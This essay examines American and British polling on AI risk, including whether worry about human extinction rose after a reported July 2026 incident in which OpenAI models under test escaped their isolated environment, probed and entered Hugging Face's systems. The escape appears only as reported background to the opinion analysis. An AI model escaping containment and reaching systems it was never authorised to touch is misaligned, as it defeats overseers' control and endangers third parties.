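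Minor changes of wording often make little difference. YouGov randomly assigned people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause in AI development. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with the supporters' argument and 60% with arguments from both sides. A trend is therefore fairly trustworthy if the pollster keeps the same question, but comparisons between different questions can mislead badly. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in September, after an AI had escaped from a test at OpenAI, that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. This does not show a 28-point rise from YouGov's 45%, because the two polls asked different questions.

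### Concern without importance

*Issue importance* is how highly people rank a problem against others, as distinct from whether they say it concerns them. In The Argument's poll of 29 May to 3 June 2026, 27% of voters thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Most of those who thought extinction likely, 25% of all voters, did not put AI in their top two.

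By subtraction, about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and ranked AI that highly, which is roughly 7% of those who thought it likely. The other 4% who ranked AI highly did not think extinction likely, and they make up 5% or 6% of the 73% of voters who held that view. Rounding makes these figures approximate, but voters who thought extinction likely treated AI as a leading issue only slightly more often than other voters did.

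This may mean that many "likely" answers are passing thoughts about a question people had not considered before the pollster called. Or people may believe their answer but not act on it, because they think extinction is far off or that voting can't prevent it. Jain's title goes too far in claiming that they "don't care". Voters could list only two issues, so someone worried about rent and health care could not also list AI.

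Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, argue that AI danger stays theoretical for voters until it affects their own lives, and that opinion can then move quickly. Jain compares this to abortion. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but they gave little indication of how much doing so would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it in 2022. As further evidence, The Argument found that voters oppose a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI is already most common. Yank-Jacobs worries that it may take a crisis to make AI an important issue.

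The explanation is plausible, but the poll did not test it, and software engineering differs from jobs like nursing in many other ways. If it is right, an AI failure today might affect how important voters consider AI more than how worried they are about it. An alarming incident could make AI a higher priority for voters without changing how many of them think extinction is likely, and a pollster who asked only about extinction would miss the effect.

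### Nearer harms worry people more

YouGov's 2026 poll also asked about 15 other possible results of AI, and each worried more people than extinction did. Deepfakes and the erosion of privacy each concerned 81% of respondents, and the replacement of human jobs concerned 76%. The reinforcement of social biases ranked lowest of the 15 at 65%, compared with 45% for extinction. The gap between deepfakes and extinction was wider among people who were very concerned, at 63% for deepfakes and 18% for extinction.

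A decline of human oversight in decision-making was also near the top, at 80%. Respondents probably thought of banks or hospitals letting software make decisions, rather than of an AI escaping human control. Still, far more people seem to worry about control than about extinction, and a control failure would probably relate to a fear they already have. Extinction may also be harder to imagine, and 18% of respondents were not sure how they felt about it. Another 38% were unconcerned, perhaps because they doubt that AI will become capable enough or trust people to control it.

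Concern about job losses has risen the most consistently. Pew found that the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Gallup, which asks about the next ten years, found a rise from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026. This trend is relevant to the claim that mistakes lead people to dismiss AI, because people who think AI can't do the work have little reason to fear that it will replace workers. Opinion of AI's abilities has also risen a little. Since 2023, Gallup's respondents have become less likely to think that AI is worse than people at driving, financial advice and medical advice, although they still rate it below people on nearly everything.

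Nearness alone can't explain which harms worry people most, because more people worry about AI's effect on jobs and the economy in general than about its effect on their own work. 76% of Americans were concerned that AI would replace human jobs, but only 36% of workers were concerned about losing their own job, hours or pay. In Britain, researchers at King's College London found that seven in ten people worried about AI's economic impact, with somewhat less concern about their own jobs.

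### Outside the United States

Americans and Britons may be unusually wary of AI. *What does the public think about AI*, an overview of surveys, notes that people in China and India are often more positive about it. That finding concerns AI in general, and people can be optimistic about a technology while fearing its worst outcome. For example, frequent AI users in the United States were the most worried about extinction in 2023 and, in later polls, the most hopeful about AI's effect on society.

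The British poll of December 2025 shows that people can both distrust AI and fear it. YouGov found that 42% of Britons distrusted information and recommendations from AI, while 60% distrusted AI that makes decisions or takes actions. It also found that 72% would never let AI act on their behalf without approving each action. Since 75% were concerned about a threat to humanity from AI, at least a sixth of Britons must both distrust what AI tells them and worry about that threat, so any mistakes they have seen chatbots make have not convinced them that AI is harmless.

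## Did worry rise after AI models escaped their tests in 2026?

In July 2026 the public learned that AI models OpenAI was testing had escaped their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Other developers and evaluators then reported incidents of their own. These were failures of control rather than capability, because the models had the skill to do what they did but nobody had authorised it.

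Few AI failures seem likelier than these escapes to have high signal value, meaning that people take them as a sign of worse to come. The escapes were strange, and they suggested that a leading developer could not contain its own product. Because the models reached another company's systems, people could not easily reassure themselves that the safeguards had worked. If worry about long-term AI danger did not rise after July, that would cast doubt on the claim that control failures alarm people.

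Polls suggest that worry did rise, mainly among American liberals. They are much less clear about why.

### Opinion before the escapes

The best baseline is the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports two waves of a survey of American adults. The first wave (1,330 people) ran from 17 February to 20 March. The second (1,320 people) ran from 16 June to 19 July, too early for the escapes to have had much effect. Respondents in both waves said whether they expected AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years to be positive or negative. The share who said negative fell from 41.9% to 39.5%, a difference that chance could explain. The 1,241 people who took part in both waves also barely changed their answers.

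A poll taken after an event can pick up a trend that was already under way, but there was no such trend on Annenberg's question. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area, however, rose from 49% to 61% in the same four months, with increases among both Republicans (39% to 54%) and Democrats (57% to 69%). So opinion on an AI issue can move by 12 points without an escaped model causing it. Quinnipiac University had found in March that opponents of a local data centre mostly objected to electricity costs and water use, which are among the most immediate and concrete effects of AI.

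Concern about extinction was already rising, unlike Annenberg's measure. YouGov's figure rose from 36% at the end of 2024 to 45% in the poll that ended on 2 April 2026, or nine points in 16 months. At that pace, it would have reached about 48% by mid-September even without the escapes.

### The September polls

Several pollsters asked Americans about AI in September, but most of the striking results came from questions with no earlier results for comparison. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a poll for the news outlet Politico in which 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Quinnipiac University found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% very concerned. According to CBS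 News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly in a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC.

| Poll | In the field | Adults | Result | Earlier answer to the same question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
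| Politico, in The Express Tribune | 13–15 September | 2,064 | 63% see at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | None given |
| AP-NORC, in Labow | 24–28 September | 2,140 | 64% think AI is developing too fast | None given |
| Quinnipiac University | Released 30 September | Not given | 73% are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | None given |
| Quinnipiac University | Released 30 September | Not given | 53% expect more harm than good from AI in their day-to-day lives | 55% in March |

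The last column has gaps partly because pollsters write new questions about a subject when an event makes it important. The figures that get the most attention afterwards therefore tend to have no baseline.

The Argument surveyed voters in June, but its results can't supply the missing data because it asked whether extinction from AI was likely, while Politico asked how big the risk was. Someone who puts the chance at 10% could reasonably answer "unlikely" to The Argument and "moderate" to Politico.

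Only one result in the table can be compared with an earlier poll, and it shows no rise in pessimism about AI in Americans' daily lives between March and September. Quinnipiac University interviewed 1,397 adults between 19 and 23 March, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. The share expecting more harm than good has since fallen by two points, which is within that margin, and the share expecting more good than harm was 34% both times.

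### Did concern about extinction rise?

The most useful comparison comes from YouGov, which has asked people since 2023 whether they are concerned that AI will end the human race. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September, reports that the share who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives.

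That comparison covers three years, and only the last two months came after the escapes. The April 2026 poll helps to narrow the period. For simplicity, this estimate assumes that liberals, conservatives and everyone else each make up a third of the country. For the national figure to have stayed at April's 45%, everyone else would have had to average 30% in September, far below both liberals and conservatives. If they were instead halfway between the two, the national figure would have been about 52%. So concern about extinction probably rose between April and September.

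The existing trend would account for about three points of the seven-point rise. The remaining four or so could be chance, since the April poll had a margin of error of about four points. The size of that remainder also depends on a guess about people who are neither liberal nor conservative.

Other evidence points the same way but adds little precision. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll for The Economist fielded between 18 and 21 September, reports the rise in its title. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also found rising worry, but the wording of the British questions changed too. In December 2025 YouGov asked Britons how concerned they were that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, whereas on 10 September 2026 it asked whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic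 or unrealistic prospect". Someone could think that prospect unrealistic and still be concerned about a lesser threat, so comparing answers to the two questions can't establish a trend.

### The partisan split

In 2023 conservatives were, if anything, slightly more concerned than liberals about AI ending the human race. By September 2026 liberals were more concerned by 17 points. Democrats and Republicans already disagreed about AI in the spring, before the escapes, so this gap may not mean that the two sides interpreted the escapes differently.

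| Question | When (2026) | Democrats, liberals or Harris voters | Republicans, conservatives or Trump voters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race | February–March | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| Very concerned about AI | March | 49% | 28% | 21 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | June–July | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | September | 70% | 60% | 10 |
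| Concerned that AI will end the human race | September | 61% | 44% | 17 |
| AI's risks are "very serious" | September | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AI is developing too fast | September | 76% | 54% | 22 |

The first row comes from YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, a survey of 2,177 citizens whose question did not name AI. The rows also compare different groups, because some pollsters divide people by party, some by ideology and some by 2024 vote. With those cautions, the gap on general questions about AI was about as wide in March as in September. On questions about the end of humanity, the gap was 9 points before July and either 10 or 17 points after, depending on the poll.

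Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) suggests that Democrats and Republicans have been switching positions on AI for some time. Between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, confidence in AI fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans, while the national figure hardly changed. President Trump has made AI development a priority and dismisses warnings about existential risk, which gives Republicans a reason to worry less and Democrats a reason to stay worried. On 16 September, Democratic Senator Chris Van Hollen called to "pump the brakes" until rules are in place, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

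Party politics could therefore be hiding an effect of the escapes or creating the appearance of one. Liberals' concern about extinction has risen by 19 points since 2023, while conservatives' has fallen by 1. If events raised everyone's concern by the same amount, and politics then pushed liberals up and conservatives down by equal amounts, the shared rise would be 9 points and the political push 10. But the figures fit just as well if liberals changed their minds for political reasons and events had no effect on conservatives.

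Politics does not fully explain how worried people are about AI. In the Politico poll, 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, although Trump plays the risk down. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% trusted the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. Many voters do not yet seem to have a party position on AI to follow.

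### Warnings, elections and jobs

The strongest alternative to the escapes as an explanation is a series of warnings from the AI industry. By mid-September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all called for slowing the development of advanced AI. Politico conducted its poll during the same days, and YouGov introduced its British findings by referring to "a series of warnings" that week. Warnings alone seem able to produce this much concern. In April 2023, before any AI had escaped a test, concern about extinction reached 46% soon after a widely reported open letter.

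About half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make the products look more powerful. The escapes may have made the warnings more believable, because they are harder to dismiss as marketing.

That possibility makes the two explanations hard to separate. Quinnipiac University's September release opens with "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", which combines the incidents and the warnings, and many respondents probably combined them too. The Express Tribune's report on Politico's poll, published the same day as the poll, linked to a new story about OpenAI's agents probing Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the break-in. In Kasperson and colleagues' terms, the company leaders acted as stations that amplified the signal. If the leaders spoke up because of what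 happened in July, their warnings were one way the escapes reached the public, but if they would have spoken anyway, the warnings were a separate cause.

The midterm elections are a less likely explanation for the rise in worry. AI was already a campaign issue in March, when The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reported that investors and executives such as Marc Andreessen and Greg Brockman had put tens of millions of dollars into electing AI-friendly candidates. But the fights it describes were mostly about data centres, and anger about electricity bills gives voters no obvious reason to start worrying about extinction. Worry also rose in Britain, which had no midterms.

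Fear for jobs does not fit the timing well either, because it had risen steeply before the escapes. In March, 70% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier, and in May a CBS News poll of 2,064 adults found that most people, young and old, expected fewer jobs. If fear for jobs were spilling over into fear of extinction, it would probably also have made people more negative about AI in their day-to-day lives, but their views on that stayed flat. The spillover can't be ruled out, because Quinnipiac did not report on the jobs question in September, and people may expect others to lose jobs without expecting their own lives to change.

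### Does the pattern look like signal value?

If people took the escapes as a sign of what more capable AI might do, worry about losing control and about human survival should have risen more than worry about everyday harm. The polls roughly fit this pattern, since concern about extinction probably rose while answers to Quinnipiac's question about everyday harm stayed flat. But we would expect the same pattern if people were responding to the leaders' warnings, which were also about human survival rather than everyday harm.

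A control failure should also make people worry more specifically about AI acting on its own. Two months after autonomous agents broke into another company's systems, Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents. This does not refute signal value, because the share who chose agents might have been even lower in the spring. But it does suggest that the escapes did not displace the older, more familiar fear of people misusing AI.

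Perhaps people drew a lesson about the AI companies. Historical cases collected by Kasperson and colleagues suggest that an accident alarms people when it shows that the managers are not in control. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Both figures would also fit a public that had distrusted technology companies for years, and the September results don't show which explanation is right.

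In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted this, although the parties were 22 points apart on whether AI was developing too fast. Concern may have had little room to rise, since 80% of YouGov's respondents in April were already concerned about a decline of human oversight in decision-making.

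Americans preferred slowing AI development to stopping it in polls by CBS News and Quinnipiac. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% chose to slow down, while 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Politico asked people to choose between pausing and continuing, and 48% wanted a pause while 31% wanted to continue. Support for a pause was probably higher there partly because there was no middle option, so the 48% is not good evidence that opinion hardened after July.

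### Why before and after are not enough

The difference between a March poll and a September poll reflects everything that happened in between. Researchers usually deal with this by checking whether opinions also changed among people who missed the event. With national news, there is no such group, or at least nobody identified one. Kasperson and colleagues' account of Three Mile Island has the same weakness.

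Asking people whether they have heard of the incidents would partly solve this problem. Neither Labow's summary of the AP-NORC poll nor The Express Tribune's account of the Politico one gives such a figure, and Annenberg asks only how much people have heard about AI in general. People who follow the news closely also differ from those who don't. In Annenberg's second wave, 91% of heavy AI users had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, compared with 53% of people who had not used it in the past month. Only 29% of the heavy users expected a negative impact, compared with 54% of the non-users. If a poll found that well-informed people were more or less worried, the pollster would still have to separate the effect of the escapes from these other differences.

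The escapes came in July and the most prominent warnings in September, so timing offers a better test of whether the escapes raised worry. If worry jumped by early August, those warnings can't have caused it. The polls for Politico, The Economist and AP-NORC all took place after both, so they can't separate the two effects.

The Rutgers survey might show whether worry rose. Rutgers interviewed 5,154 adults between 5 July and 1 August, and news of the escapes came out during that period. People did not choose their interview date with the escapes in mind, so comparing answers from before and after the news would be close to a natural experiment, like the studies of warm days and climate opinion. If the news fell near the middle, there would be about 2,500 people on each side, and a jump of four points or more would probably be detectable. But people who answer an online survey in its first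 week may differ from those who answer in its last, and Rutgers reports on confidence in AI, which is a poor substitute for worry about extinction.

A third Annenberg wave would better show who changed their mind, because it could re-survey people whose opinions before July are on record. Following the same people also makes small changes easier to detect. On the question about AI's impact, the margin of error for the change was 4.8 points between the two full samples and 3.7 points among people who answered twice.

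The September polls also came too soon to show whether any rise in worry will outlast the headlines, as it should if people learned something from the escapes. YouGov asked Americans its question about AI's effects on society again on 5 November, but their answers may reflect views on jobs or deepfakes as easily as extinction. A better test would be to repeat the version that mentions the end of the human race, in a month with little AI news and no warnings from AI companies.

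## Do doubters point to today's failures?

Polls rarely ask people why they aren't worried about long-term AI danger. If AI's silly mistakes reassure people, we would expect some doubters to give those mistakes as a reason. In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked doubters for their reasons, and very few mentioned anything AI had got wrong.

### What doubters wrote

The doubters disagreed with a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities had already found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Its paper *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* covers a follow-up in which 1,101 Americans from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, rated their agreement and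 briefly explained their answer. This time 31.2% disagreed, and the researchers sorted those 342 explanations by theme.

| Reason | Share of doubters | Approximate number | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other priorities | 36% | 123 | Climate change or nuclear war is worse, or more urgent |
| Not extinction | 23.4% | 80 | AI won't wipe us out, though it may do other harm |
| Not yet | 21.6% | 74 | The danger is far off, or today's AI is too weak |
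| Under our control | 8.8% | 30 | AI only does what people program it to do |
| Benefits | 8.8% | 30 | AI will do more good than harm |
| Not capable | 5% | 17 | AI has no consciousness, emotions or independence |
| Science fiction | 2.9% | 10 | People have watched too many films |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one answer could contain several reasons.

No theme covers AI's mistakes, but two of the answers Rethink Priorities prints mention them. One person wrote, "I can't even get Siri to reliable dictate my text messages", and took this as a sign that extinction was not close. Dictation is easy for people, so the remark fits the idea that failures on easy tasks look especially damning. Another person thought hallucinations meant that AI "probably won't ever be in a position to directly cause an extinction".

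Both answers are among 13 printed examples of the "not yet" theme. A third example mentions a controversy over the companion chatbot Replika, but as a harm AI can already do, not as a reason for doubt. If the 13 examples were typical, about 11 of the 342 doubters would have cited a mistake, though this is a rough guess because the researchers chose the examples. Even if everyone who wrote "not yet" or "not capable" had a mistake in mind, that would be at most 91 people, or 8% of the whole sample.

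### From "not yet" to "no need to act"

Many more people reasoned that because AI isn't dangerous now, nobody needs to make it a priority now. Rethink Priorities remarks that many respondents seemed to think this needed no further explanation. But it follows only if AI will stay harmless for a good while and people could still solve the problem once it became dangerous. Respondents may have believed both without saying so. Some did give a timescale, such as a century.

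One person who wrote a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity pointed out that 39 years later everyone was still here. This argument also relies on experience, but of failed warnings about AI rather than AI's own failures.

Many "not yet" answers depend on what AI was like in 2023. One respondent wrote that AI was "just taking information and rewriting it", and another that it was not intelligent enough to make its own decisions. The OpenAI models that escaped in July 2026 did far more than rewrite information. People who heard about the escape, and had been unworried only because AI couldn't act on its own, no longer have that reason.

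Some of the people who trusted human control based that trust on what works today. One thought that AI companies "clearly can control exactly what it does" because most of their products filter out illegal or sexual content. The sexualised images that Grok produced in 2026 are a counterexample. A broken filter or an escape weakens the belief that people are in control, whereas an invented reference supports a different reason for doubt, the belief that AI is not dangerous yet.

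### Why stated reasons can mislead

People often don't know why they believe something, and Rethink Priorities warns that the explanations they give may be rationalisations. This is especially relevant here because people don't notice attribute substitution. Someone whose low opinion of AI came from a chatbot's blunders might sincerely write that climate change is more urgent. The person who mentioned Siri may have dismissed the danger long before and picked Siri as an illustration. The rarity of remarks about AI's mistakes is therefore only weak evidence that those mistakes don't reassure people.

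The statement also encouraged people to compare AI with pandemics and nuclear war by naming them, and many did ("It's not nuclear war bad"). The 36% therefore probably overstates how often people would think of other priorities unprompted. Some of those who made the comparison may have been fairly worried about AI and objected only to the ranking.

Open questions also miss beliefs that people hold but don't think to mention. In an American survey from the same year, described in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), 57.2% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems. Only 8.8% of Rethink Priorities' doubters mentioned anything similar, though the belief is presumably at least as common among them as among the public. Likewise, many more than 11 doubters might have agreed, if asked, that AI makes too many mistakes to be dangerous.

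The sample was small and young, with a median age of 30 among the doubters, and Rethink Priorities did not weight it to match the population. The data are also three years old. YouGov's polls since then show concern about extinction rising among liberals but not conservatives, so today's doubters are probably more conservative, with a different mix of reasons.

Newer surveys with open questions have covered other topics. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center (2025) asked 5,023 American adults to describe AI's risks and benefits to society in their own words. The answers can show what worries people, but not why others are calm.

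### What people believe about AI's limits

Most Americans now know that AI can be wrong. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin survey of 2,519 adults from October 2025. In the survey, 53.3% said AI had given them a wrong answer that sounded real, and 74.4% agreed that even a definitive answer might be wrong. Fewer, 46.6%, had heard that AI can "hallucinate" or make things up.

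This knowledge often goes together with worry. In the same survey, 48.6% rated AI's risk to society in the top two points of a five-point scale, so at least 23% of respondents must have both known that a confident answer can be wrong and rated the risk highly. But they may have had the wrong answers themselves in mind, since the question did not mention more capable systems.

Eom and colleagues also found that 41.5% of respondents agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", while 33.3% disagreed. Someone who believes this can still fear what criminals or governments might do with AI, but has little reason to fear AI escaping human control. Only 22.3% thought these systems could make the right decisions without human supervision, so people can hold this belief without a high opinion of the technology. The survey took place nine months before the news of OpenAI's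 escaped models, so repeating the question could show whether the news changed anyone's mind.

Another belief about AI's limits is that it will never surpass human intelligence. Most Americans thought this likely in an October 2025 survey of 1,770 adults, which also asked about four other predictions (Yahoo/YouGov, 2025).

| Prediction | Very or somewhat likely |
|---|---|
| AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence | 61% |
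| AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 64% |
| AI will be so advanced that it helps to solve problems like cancer and climate change | 60% |
| AI will be so intellectually advanced that humans can't control it | 63% |
| AI will destroy humanity | 53% |

A majority called each of these likely, although some are hard to reconcile. At least about a quarter of respondents must have said both that AI will never surpass human intelligence and that it will become too intellectually advanced to control. The question had no "not sure" option, so people without an opinion had to pick a side, and many may have leaned towards "likely" each time. The 61% is therefore poor evidence that people firmly believe AI will never surpass human intelligence.

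Swedes gave similar answers to yes-or-no questions. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) surveyed 1,026 people in 2024 for *When Will AI Transform Society?*. Only 28.4% thought AI would lead to machines that do every job as well as humans, but 33.9% expected superintelligent machines beyond human control.

Fors Connolly and colleagues also used a statistical model to group people by their pattern of answers. They classed 46.7% as optimists, 42.2% as ambivalent and 11.2% as sceptics, who expected little from AI, good or bad. Nearly all the optimists (96%) expected major medical breakthroughs, and only 11% expected AI to escape human control. By these figures, roughly six in ten of the Swedes who did not expect uncontrollable AI were optimists. Most unworried people in Sweden therefore expected AI to turn out well, and a chatbot's mistakes do little to explain that optimism. Still, an optimist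 could expect AI to find new drugs and think it too limited to be dangerous.

### Does more contact with flawed AI lower worry?

People who use AI every day see the most of its mistakes. If mistakes were reassuring, daily users should be noticeably less worried, but Rutgers found in July 2026 that 48% of them were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults. Daily users make up 27% of adults, so about 51% of everyone else must have been worried, and a three-point gap could easily be chance.

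Daily users also see AI succeed. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* (2026) reports a poll from the same month in which 44% of Americans said AI was better than people at factual questions and 18% said it was worse. The split on complex reasoning was 33% to 28%, and on creativity more respondents favored people. On all three, heavy users were more likely to rate AI above people than those who rarely or never used it. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 85% of people who had used a chatbot called it helpful. These results go against the first step of the reassuring claim, that seeing errors lowers people's opinion of AI. But people who find AI useless presumably stop using it, so a survey of heavy users leaves out those whom its mistakes put off most.

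The trend over time also doesn't support the idea that using AI calms people. Between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, the share of Americans who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% to 72%. Over the same period, the share who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%, according to Rutgers. Other events in those months may have contributed to the anger, and neither anger nor general worry is the same as fear of extinction.

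Using AI doesn't seem to teach people much about it either. Rutgers researchers asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. The average score was 48% overall and 49% among daily users. Yet 82% of daily users said they understood the basics, compared with 59% of all adults. Daily users may have firm views about what AI will never do without knowing more about it than other people.

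There is one hint in the other direction. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans between May 2023 and August 2024, and used language models to score how competent and how warm each one made AI seem. Competence scores fell by 8%, and concern about extinction was also falling in YouGov's polls. People may have become less afraid as they learned how clumsy chatbots were. But warmth scores rose by 41%, so it is just as possible that people became less afraid because AI seemed friendlier. Two trends over the same period are also weak evidence that one caused the other.

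### Do experts and lay people picture different machines?

Some people who worry about long-term AI danger think AI researchers and the public disagree about it because they picture different machines. On this view, researchers think of the systems they work with. Until recently these answered questions, forgot the conversation and had no goals of their own, so the idea that one might take over the world sounded absurd. People outside the field think of machines from fiction, which pursue their own goals. They are alarmed to hear that companies are building something smarter than humans, but they may not believe it will happen soon. If so, opinion could change very quickly once real systems start to resemble the fictional ones.

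Others in the same debates believe almost the opposite about the public. They think ordinary people dismiss the danger because they see AI as weak, and that disliking AI makes people more likely to see it that way.

In the data from Cheng and colleagues, lay people's most common metaphors for AI were a tool (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%). Only about 14% of the metaphors were characters from fiction or folklore, counting robots (8%, including the Terminator), genies and gods. But the researchers asked for "the best metaphor for how AI works", which steers people towards the AI they know. The same person might think of a search engine when answering that question and of the Terminator when a pollster mentions extinction.

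The doubters Rethink Priorities surveyed also sound more like the researchers in this argument than like the lay people, since they wrote about Siri, hallucinations and AI merely rewording text. But people frightened by fictional machines would probably have agreed with the CAIS statement, and Rethink Priorities did not code the answers of people who agreed.

People's concern seems to depend on which AI they have in mind. *Perceptions of Sentient AI* reports that people were more concerned about sentient AI than about AI in general. In the Wisconsin survey, 48.6% saw AI as highly risky for society, but only 40.3% said so of generative AI such as ChatGPT. The survey's description of AI mentioned the military and machines that work without human supervision, while its description of generative AI called it a tool. The eight-point gap might come from this wording or from people's own experience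 with chatbots.

The claim about experts is partly right. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in mid-2024 what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3.4% of answers concerned existential risk, against 10.6% for malicious use and 9.9% for misuse. One researcher worried about people using "way more 'stupid' AI" for their own benefit, rather than about a rogue superintelligence. But hallucinations and other limits on performance accounted for 4% of answers, so even among experts AI's mistakes were rarely the main worry.

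But people who name one worry may still have others. In 2023, AI researchers put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at 9% on average, so they were hardly dismissing the danger. O'Donovan and colleagues found that when AI researchers and the British public chose from the same list of harms, both had the same top three worries: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

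Researchers were more clearly divided over how capable AI will become. About half (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or keeping AI aligned with human interests as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was the main worry of 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. So researchers who doubt AI's future abilities seem less afraid of it, as the reassuring claim predicts, although about 95% of those who thought AGI inevitable also had a different main worry.

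Only 7.6% of the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues contacted took part, and they answered two years before models escaped their tests. If researchers judge the danger by existing systems, those escapes should have alarmed them more than they alarmed the public. Repeating the survey now would test this.

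## Does concern about present AI harms crowd out concern about future ones?

Most of the skeptics in Rethink Priorities' survey thought that other dangers mattered more than extinction from AI, and the harms AI already causes could also compete for people's concern. Someone anxious about deepfakes and their own job may have little concern left for AI that doesn't exist yet. If so, an AI failure could make people more worried about present AI and less worried about future AI, regardless of how capable they expect it to become.

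### A limited supply of worry

The *finite pool of worry* is the hypothesis that worrying more about one danger leaves less worry for others. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) traces it to the psychologist Elke Weber, who proposed it in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. Weber later applied it to global warming. If the hypothesis is right, people should worry less about a distant danger whenever something more urgent goes wrong.

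*Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reviews early evidence for the idea that concern about one problem crowds out concern about others. Among Argentine farmers, greater concern about the climate was associated with less concern about politics. Climate concern fell in Britain and the United States during an economic recession. After Japan's 2011 earthquake and nuclear disaster, concern about some threats rose while concern about others fell.

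Evensen and colleagues, quoting an earlier paper by Whitmarsh, write that lost concern in the British case was "expressed through doubt about the reality or severity of the issue". People did not say that they had run out of worry. If concern about AI works the same way, someone preoccupied with present harms might sincerely say that losing control of AI is science fiction. A pollster would have trouble telling this person from one who dismisses the danger because chatbots make silly mistakes.

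### The pandemic and the war in Ukraine

The COVID-19 pandemic was a much harder test. Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during lockdown. The average answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale, or about 0.09 SD. People became slightly surer that climate change was real. Asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% COVID-19.

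Attention to climate change did decline during the pandemic, however. Tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% of location-tagged British tweets in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in the following months. Błaszczyk and Dyczek describe work by Sisco and colleagues, who found that people in several countries paid less attention to climate change during the pandemic, but that their worry about it often held steady and sometimes rose. Sisco and colleagues therefore distinguish a finite pool of attention from a finite pool of worry.

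A Norwegian study, however, found a small drop in climate concern during the pandemic. In a large survey experiment, Europeans supported climate policies less when the text they read also mentioned COVID-19 or Russian military aggression. But support for a policy can fall because people want to spend the money on something else, even if they are as worried as before.

Błaszczyk and Dyczek studied worry about climate-related bad weather among people already facing a severe danger, the war in Ukraine. In autumn 2023 they asked 2,014 Ukrainian adults by telephone how much the war had changed their lives, from 0 to 10, and how worried they were about suffering from such weather in the next three years. About 56% of those who answered 10 were rather or very worried, compared with 44% of those who answered 0 to 5 and 40% of those who answered 6 to 9. The gap between the most and least affected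 people remained after the researchers adjusted for age, gender and region.

This is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts, but a single survey can't show that the war caused the extra worry. People who choose the top of one scale may tend to choose the top of others. Some respondents may have been thinking of the war's own environmental damage, such as the destruction of the Kakhovka dam. The question also covered the next three years, so the answers are weak evidence of how much people worry about a distant danger.

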